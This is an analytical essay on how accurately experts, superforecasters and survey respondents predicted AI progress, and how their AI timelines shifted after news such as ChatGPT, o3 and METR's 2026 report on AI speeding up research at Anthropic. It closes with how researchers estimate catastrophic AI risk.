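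The tournament's forecasters were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests that forecasters are not simply too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

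Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Extending the trend works well for such questions and requires no understanding of AI.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The leaders of AI companies have mostly made the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September 2026 the site had settled five. It counted one as correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. It counted four as wrong:

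- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

Only one in five of the site's predictions succeeded, but the site picks the most prominent ones, which tend to be the most extreme. It is also hard to say when an agent has "joined the workforce". Todd judges the company leaders less harshly and thinks that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to eighteen months. A prediction that comes true a year late is still a miss, but it is far closer than the researchers' date for the mathematics problem.

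This doesn't prove that the leaders have better judgement, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good when progress is fast. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to promise a lot, so the dates they give publicly may not match what they believe. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come.

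A wider group of people were too optimistic about AI in a trial by METR. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the team randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts said 38%, and the programmers themselves said 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

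After the trial, the programmers still mistakenly thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Such a large error could persist partly because a programmer who uses AI for a task never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so daily experience gives her no clear feedback on whether it helps.

The trial was small, though, and it tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their code extremely well. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many participants had also become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they wanted to use it for. The trial therefore probably missed the cases where AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design.

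The experts were wrong about early 2025, but a forecast of a substantial speed-up may have been only about a year too early. They wrongly assumed that an AI system that does well on programming tests will save an expert time on her own project.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

The AI Impacts surveys give reason to doubt an assumption behind all these comparisons, that a forecast is a fixed opinion which a survey simply records. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

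Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task (high-level machine intelligence) by 2047 and every occupation (full automation) by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. People answered the question about occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then naming a job they thought would be among the last that machines took over. Thinking about a difficult job may make the whole process seem slower. Some people may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question asked only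 what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences explains the gap.

Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask for them. Half the participants named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

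These figures depend on curves that Grace's team fitted to the answers, but the effect is also plain in the raw data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives these median answers:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

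In the first row, one group put the chance at 50% within 20 years, while the other put it at only 30% for the same period. The survey assigned people to the two versions of the question at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a real difference of opinion between the groups. Many of the researchers probably had no settled forecast and worked one out when they saw the question, so the years or probabilities in it may have acted as anchors.

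The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations and used medians where Grace's team had used averages. This put the 50% point at 2073, although he is unsure that medians are the better choice. Reporters usually quote only the 2047 figure. If one survey gives a later date than another, researchers may therefore seem to have changed their minds when only the question or the arithmetic has changed.

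Framing can't explain all of the error in the mathematics forecast, however. If one way of asking also doubled the predicted wait here, with 2054 as the midpoint, one group would have said about 2044 and the other about 2064. Even 2044 is 18 years too late.

### Straight lines and older trends

People are bad at judging exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of such a series and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

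Todd thinks he made a version of this mistake. Suppose a benchmark score doubles every six months, starting at 2%. After the first six months it is 4%, and somebody who thinks in straight lines expects another two points every half-year, or 12% after two and a half years. The correct answer is 64%. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. (Such growth must slow down eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.)

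The panel's time-horizon forecast allows a test of this explanation. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would have risen from 0.75 to 1.5 hours in the seven months before the survey. A straight line through those points reaches only 2.4 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, so linear thinking does not explain it.

A horizon of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what the older exponential trend would predict. Growth from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the trend from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, which is nearly the same pace. If the horizon had doubled every four months from April, it would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six.

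Cotra, who now works at METR, described her own reasoning in similar terms. In January 2026 she forecast the 50% time horizon for that December. This horizon is longer than the 80% horizon because AI has to succeed only half the time. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. Todd's forecasts, too, often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

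Forecasting courses teach people to start from the long-run trend, which is often right because a few fast months can easily be noise. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate alone was barely enough to tell a small improvement from an enormous one. But when the trend really has changed, a forecaster who keeps averaging it with the old one will adjust too slowly. Massey and Wu's participants made a similar error when they underreacted to clear signs that the source of the balls had switched.

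The horizon also need not keep doubling at a steady pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who knew this could have had good reason to expect a slowdown. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now find progress harder to track. The full title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

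The panel forecast slower progress on FrontierMath than either kind of extrapolation did. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The panel's forecast of 75% at the end of 2030 implied a rise of only about nine points a year after that. The experts apparently expected, reasonably but wrongly, that the remaining problems would be much harder for AI than the ones it had already solved.

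Slow revision may also have contributed, but to detect it we would need several forecasts from the same person.

### Vague questions

Some forecasts may seem wrong because people understood the question in different ways. In October 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus posted *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), and by mid-2026 the median answer from 17 people was December 2035. The question requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Someone who expected a proof in 2026 might sensibly have given a later date to allow time for publication.

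The panel's question was easier to satisfy, because substantial help from AI was enough. The AI Impacts question was easier in another way, because a task in its 2023 survey was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year of choosing to. By that definition, AI may have passed the test some months before September 2026. The researchers' error would then be slightly larger, so vague wording does little to excuse their forecast of 2054.

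It does cause trouble for broader questions. The institute described three scenarios, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked the panel which one panellists would choose in 2030 as the best match for the real world. The summary in *Introducing LEAP* said that experts gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. A reader objected that this misreported the answers. "Rapid" could be the closest of the three descriptions even if AI never wrote a good novel, so nobody should later score the experts as if they had predicted one.

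### Who answers the surveys

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and they may have differed from those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people optimistic about what the field can achieve. But optimists should give dates too early, and the date for the mathematics problem was far too late. If the survey did attract optimists, the forecast from the field as a whole would have been even further off.

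AI Impacts also took precautions. Its *FAQ* explains that the organisers wrote to every author they could reach from six publication venues, kept the invitation vague and paid participants. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. More responses from them would have made the overall forecast earlier, but not by decades.

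A different kind of sample did produce better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people whom the AI Digest, a website about AI, had recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were mostly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Around the end of 2024, they forecast these results for the end of 2025:

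| | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

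The survey respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and slightly too optimistic about software. Their accuracy doesn't seem to come from a belief in early human-level AI, since those who expected it after 2030 did just as well as those who expected it sooner. Their task was probably easier than that of the AI Impacts researchers, because they were forecasting one year ahead and had recent scores to work from. They may also have followed the benchmarks more closely.

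Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure they saw included an outdated figure from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, so using it would have removed only about a fifth of the error.

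### One surprise counted several times

Many of these misses happened because AI systems improved faster from 2024 onwards, so counting each one as separate evidence of bias would exaggerate how biased AI experts are. A model that is better at reasoning will probably do better at mathematics, programming and exams together, and it will also bring in more money. Epoch AI finds that scores on the benchmarks in its survey largely rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect one general ability.

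The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how much it matters whether outcomes are independent. The experts gave them probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be the product, about 0.2%, and a rival who had been certain of all four would have a likelihood ratio of about 500 in her favour. But if a single breakthrough would cause all four, and the Olympiad medal, the hardest, would never happen without the others, then the chance of all four is the chance of the medal, 8.6%, and the ratio falls to about 12.

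For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives about 32,000 if the results were independent and 43 if they all depended on the medal. The true figure must lie between these. Even 43 is fairly strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated the probability of fast progress in AI. It is much weaker evidence of a general bias, such as underestimating every new technology, and their forecasts about hydrogen and carbon removal are evidence against such a bias.

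Forecasting errors from different years are more informative than several from the same year. By 2025, the panel's experts could see that forecasters in 2022 had underestimated progress, and could have adjusted for it. They still underestimated progress, and so did the experts who forecast the time horizon in the spring of 2026. However, progress may have sped up more than once, in which case even someone who had fully learned from the first surprise would have underestimated it again.

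METR's first developer trial is closer to independent of all this, because it measured whether AI saved experts time on their own work rather than how well AI scored on a test. The economists and machine-learning experts overestimated how much time AI would save in that trial.

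## How AI timelines moved with each year's news

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Since 2022, AI researchers and forecasters have often changed their timelines after a striking new release. These changes could be reasonable updates or overreactions. The best evidence for distinguishing the two comes from people who answered the same question more than once, and from surveys that happened to be open when important news arrived.

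### The first survey after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the first two surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only about a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the next survey researchers gave dates one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. They expected AI to be able to do their own jobs 25 years sooner than researchers had forecast fourteen months before. The expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by more than half, which put the forecast date at about 2030.

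The forecast hardly changed over six years of news, then shifted by at least ten years in fourteen months. This could be correct if most of the important news came in those fourteen months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a real advance. But ChatGPT was largely a more convenient way to use a kind of model that OpenAI had been selling since 2020. Researchers who knew about those models had already seen much of the evidence, so if ChatGPT changed their minds, they may have been reacting to how vivid it was.

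The two surveys also asked different people. About 700 researchers from two publication venues answered in 2022, and 2,778 from six venues answered in 2023. A change in who answers can move the average forecast without anyone changing their mind, but this probably explains little of the shift. People who had studied in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest, but even if their share had grown by 20 percentage points, the average would have moved by only about two years.

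The shift was not obviously too large, whatever caused it. In a later AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024, researchers still didn't expect AI to solve a famous mathematics problem until about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

### When OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of a survey

AI Digest's survey about the end of 2025 is a cleaner test because OpenAI announced its o3 model about halfway through. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, could compare answers from before and after the announcement. The largest surprise was on the FrontierMath problems, where o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%.

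The result was 41%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, so the announcement moved the median from roughly 11% to 51%.

Some of this revision was unavoidable, because the announced score was already higher than the old median forecast for a year later. Anyone who believed OpenAI had to forecast at least 24%. The remaining 27 points came from expecting further progress during 2025.

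That forecast was better than its 10-point error suggests. In Epoch AI's own tests, which also decided the final result, the released o3 scored about 19% at best. By this measure, the record rose by 22 points after o3, and people had expected 27. So about half of the error came from expecting too much progress, and the other half from a starting figure that was too high. OpenAI's announced score for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, was also a poor starting point, because it counted the best of five attempts and the survey's rules allowed only one.

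Epoch AI's analyst describes the revisions as slightly too large and admits to making the same mistake in May 2025, by predicting that the FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by December. But a single result can't show that people were biased. Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the FrontierMath result, and 76.5% of these ranges contained it. An error of 10 points was therefore well within what most of them considered possible.

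The experiment was also less controlled than a laboratory one. Different people answered before and after the announcement, and they chose when to answer. The organisers added o3's score to the background notes, where it may have acted as an anchor. Even so, ignoring the announcement would have led to an error three times as large as overreacting to it did.

### Earlier, later, then earlier again

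A forecast for next December can be scored quickly, but most arguments about AI timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. A compilation from April 2026 covers forecasters who had given at least two dates for AGI and some indication of how uncertain they were.

In 2023 and 2024, most of the forecasters moved their AI timelines earlier. During 2025, many moved them later, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

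The compiler warns that these dates are not strictly comparable. People defined AGI differently, so one might mean a superhuman programmer and another AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, and some changed their definition between forecasts. The compiler also rounded the forecasts to four points in time and often had to guess how to convert people's ranges to a common form.

Two reversals in three years look like overreaction followed by correction, which diagnostic expectations predict, but the news also changed direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That was a good reason for people who had believed the scenario to move their dates later.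 The forecasters' agreement also adds little evidence, because they were all reading the same news.

Judging people by their median date can also mislead. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Her median is always about six and a half years away, so she will move it a year later after every year without AGI, although she has made no mistake and could have predicted the change.

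The rule that a Bayesian can't predict her next revision applies to probabilities. She starts with a 41% chance of AGI within five years. If a year passes without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline falls to 34%, and if it arrives during that year, the chance rises to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities of 90% and 10%, these average 41%, as the rule requires. Some of the shift in 2025 towards later dates may therefore just reflect the passing of time, and a fair test would have to use the probability of AGI by a fixed date.

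### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

Two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have left a better record than most forecasters, because they define their milestones and publish regular updates. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. These were their median dates for it:

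| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. The main measurable one was METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete. They had previously estimated that it was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

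Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this alone would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total change of about a year and a half. (The effect was probably smaller in the team's own model, which allows the doublings to speed up.)

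Kokotajlo may have counted the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6 was also one of the models behind the faster trend. He was right to make both changes if using the model taught him something that METR's tests don't measure, but not if he was impressed by the same abilities that had produced its high score.

By August, the team had added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that all three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. They described their timelines as slightly shorter than before, but less than three months later they changed them drastically.

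### A panel that answered twice

The experts and superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have changed their minds more gradually, at least on average. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale with ten levels. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Panellists spread their probability over the levels, and these are the average levels they expected:

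| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

A whole point is a large change, equivalent to moving half of one's probability from credit cards to agriculture. A quarter of the panel changed their view substantially in nine months, and many of them moved in the opposite direction to the average. They had all seen much the same public news, so some must have interpreted it very differently or answered carelessly. If carelessness moves as many people up as down, it could account for nearly three-quarters of the large rises as well as all the large falls. As with the inflation forecasters,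 a modest change in the average is weak evidence of how well individuals are revising.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. This is consistent with good learning, since they had underestimated AI progress by more and so had more to correct. They may also have read the experts' earlier answers, which the institute had published.

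We can't tell whether a rise of 0.20 was too small, because the question won't be settled until 2040 and we don't know how strong the news was. The panel also forecast AGI for the first time in this round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, expected them to agree in 2050.

### METR's report and the jump to 2027

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80%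 of the current acceleration.

Five days after METR published this, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher, the stage at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and he expected it sooner than his colleagues did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave METR's report as the most important reason for the change.

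They calculated from the report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7.) In Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a far larger speedup in researchers' work. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. If the overall pace has doubled and growth in computing power hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments haven't sped up, the work must be going four to nine times as fast.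 New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that the work is going ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Their self-reports are weak confirmation, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

### How large a revision was right?

The AI Futures Project's model had given the speed-up less than a 4% chance. Whether such a surprise justifies a large revision depends on the likelihood ratio of METR's report.

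Suppose, for simplicity, that Anthropic's progress is either 2 times or 1.2 times as fast as before. Before reading the report, a forecaster gives the larger figure a probability of 4%, roughly as in Kokotajlo's model. She thinks a superhuman AI researcher has an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the pace has doubled, and a 20% chance otherwise. Her overall probability is therefore 23%.

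METR's main measurement used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on this index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when the data were analysed in other ways, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true figure was close to 1.3 or 3.

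The table treats the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and shows what the forecaster should believe after reading the report:

| How she interprets METR's uncertainty | Likelihood ratio | Progress has doubled | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance that it is between 1.5 and 2.8 | 61 | 72% | 67% |
| 95% chance that it is between 1.3 and 3 | 18 | 42% | 47% |
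| 80% chance that it is between 1.3 and 3 | 3.4 | 12% | 28% |

She should make the same jump as the AI Futures Project if she trusts the confidence interval, but a smaller and possibly very small one if she uses METR's own broader judgement. The figures in the middle row are close to the view of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting.

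The result also depends heavily on the 4%, and there are good reasons to think it was too low. One is that the model might have been wrong. If the forecaster had been 80% sure of the model and had thought any alternative would give the speed-up a 20% chance, she should have started at 7%.

Another reason is the evidence that was already public. Anthropic had said that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated in July that AI coding tools alone must have more than doubled what its researchers could achieve, assuming that the quality of the code had not changed. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

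If this evidence should have raised the forecaster's starting probability to 15%, then even the middle row's likelihood ratio of 18 would raise her probability of a doubling to 76%, and of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 to 69%. The November jump would then be right, and the low August forecast would be the mistake. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that many people who revised their forecasts should have done so months earlier. A large revision can therefore be a sign of past underreaction as well as present overreaction.

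Converting faster progress into a date is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project's model gave a median of February 2027 when the team kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. The team had just seen the model fail, so it also tried simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is only slightly more reassuring than the agreement between three methods in August.

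The same report can also be strong evidence for one claim and weaker evidence for another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the METR report should make people expect AI to fully automate AI research much sooner. He thinks it is weaker evidence about whether progress would then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress down.

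### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and its reason for doing so was that the information could help other developers move faster.

An outsider can't read the redacted pages, however persuasive they are, and therefore has to treat METR's conclusion as the evidence and consider how often METR would reach it by mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that METR would have reported a doubling in the speed of progress even if progress was only 1.2 times as fast, perhaps because everyone relied on the same misleading internal figures. The likelihood ratio is then at most 20, just as the chance of a loose cable limited the evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos.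 Someone who initially gave a doubling a 4% chance should now give it at most about 45%.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with full access, its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it all together.

Anthropic chose what to remove, but if the public version of its August report misled anyone, it probably made them expect too little acceleration rather than too much. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the acceleration just below 2 in the private version and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, which was less definite than its public statement. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already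 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The shorter timelines from Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project mostly reflect METR's report, so treating them as independent evidence would count that report several times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of her article before publishing their own forecast. The evidence that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later is more useful as a check because it comes from METR's own tests of publicly available models.

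### What would distinguish overreaction from learning

If the November forecasts were an overreaction, later forecasts should move back towards the August ones, even if nothing contradicts METR's report. One such reversal could be a coincidence. But if the AI Futures Project keeps publishing full probability distributions for the same milestones, researchers could check whether its large revisions usually go too far, and could apply the test for excess movement to its probabilities for fixed dates.

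The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide the same kind of data for hundreds of people if it repeated a few questions several times a year. There would still be fewer independent tests than people, because many of them would be reacting to the same news. If one announcement moves 264 people in the same direction, the average shows how strongly they reacted to it, but that reaction may be right or wrong by luck. The panel would need questions that depend on different news, including some that are settled within months.

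Forecasters could also write down in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says in its full title that the writer "would radically shorten" his timelines in that case. Numbers would be even better. If forecasters had said in August how likely METR was to report a doubling, both if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027 and if it wasn't, we could compare their November revisions with the ones their own figures implied, as Tetlock did with his political experts.

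Any of these records would be harder to use if its questions were vague. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes how a burst of news about AI proving theorems convinced her that one of her predictions for the year had failed. She had said that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she looked more closely, she found it less clear than she had assumed that the prediction had failed.

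Waiting until the end of 2027 will give only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 30%. Its arrival would favour the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 2, and its absence would favour the second by 1.75. Anthropic could help more by publishing the redacted evidence once it no longer gives competitors an advantage. Outsiders could then estimate how far that evidence should have changed someone's forecast in November 2026.

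## How AI researchers judge catastrophic risk

By the end of 2027, forecasters will know whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is much harder to check. Nobody would be alive to score it if it came true, and survival would barely distinguish a researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance from one who gave it 0.1%, because it favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

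AI researchers also have no past cases to count. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million and in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. Such figures come from dividing deaths by population. But they point out that many of the risks that matter most are unique and may never have happened before.

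### Arguments in place of frequencies

Without frequencies, people have to rely on arguments. A typical argument for extinction has several steps, such as that companies will build AI far more capable than people, that it will have goals that conflict with ours, and that nobody will be able to stop it. If an argument has six steps and all of them must hold, small disagreements about each one produce a huge disagreement about the conclusion:

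| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.14% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 26% |

None of the figures in the left column looks absurd, but the conclusions differ by a factor of almost 200.

People can overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. A detailed story may sound convincing even though its steps are unlikely to all be true. But someone who cautiously gives each step of a six-step argument at most 70% can't reach an overall probability above 12%, however good the evidence is. They may also forget that AI could cause extinction in ways the argument leaves out.

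Experience doesn't correct these errors. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy would be something we could measure within a few years that indicates how the century will turn out.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts that couldn't yet be checked, rewarding participants for predicting what others would forecast. This gives them a reason to think carefully, and there is some evidence that people who do well at it also make better short-range forecasts. But it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. Short-range accuracy doesn't show whose risk estimates to trust either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts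 and superforecasters did about equally well on short-range questions.

### One question in two formats

The institute also put the tournament's main questions to 912 college graduates. They first answered in percentages, like the tournament's participants. In a follow-up survey, they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". These are the median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

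| Who answered | Format | Median answer | The same figure as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Percentage | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 0.38% | 1 in 260 |
| College graduates | Percentage | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| College graduates | 1 in X | 0.000003% | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' two answers differ by a factor of 600,000. Their answers about extinction from any cause differ by a similar factor, at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other.

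The second format came with ten examples of known probabilities, including the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn will become president of the United States (1 in 10 million). These examples may have lowered the answers. Asking for percentages may have raised answers, because people rarely use percentages below 1%. The institute changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. Like many of the researchers asked about AI timelines, the graduates probably had no settled estimate before they were asked for one.

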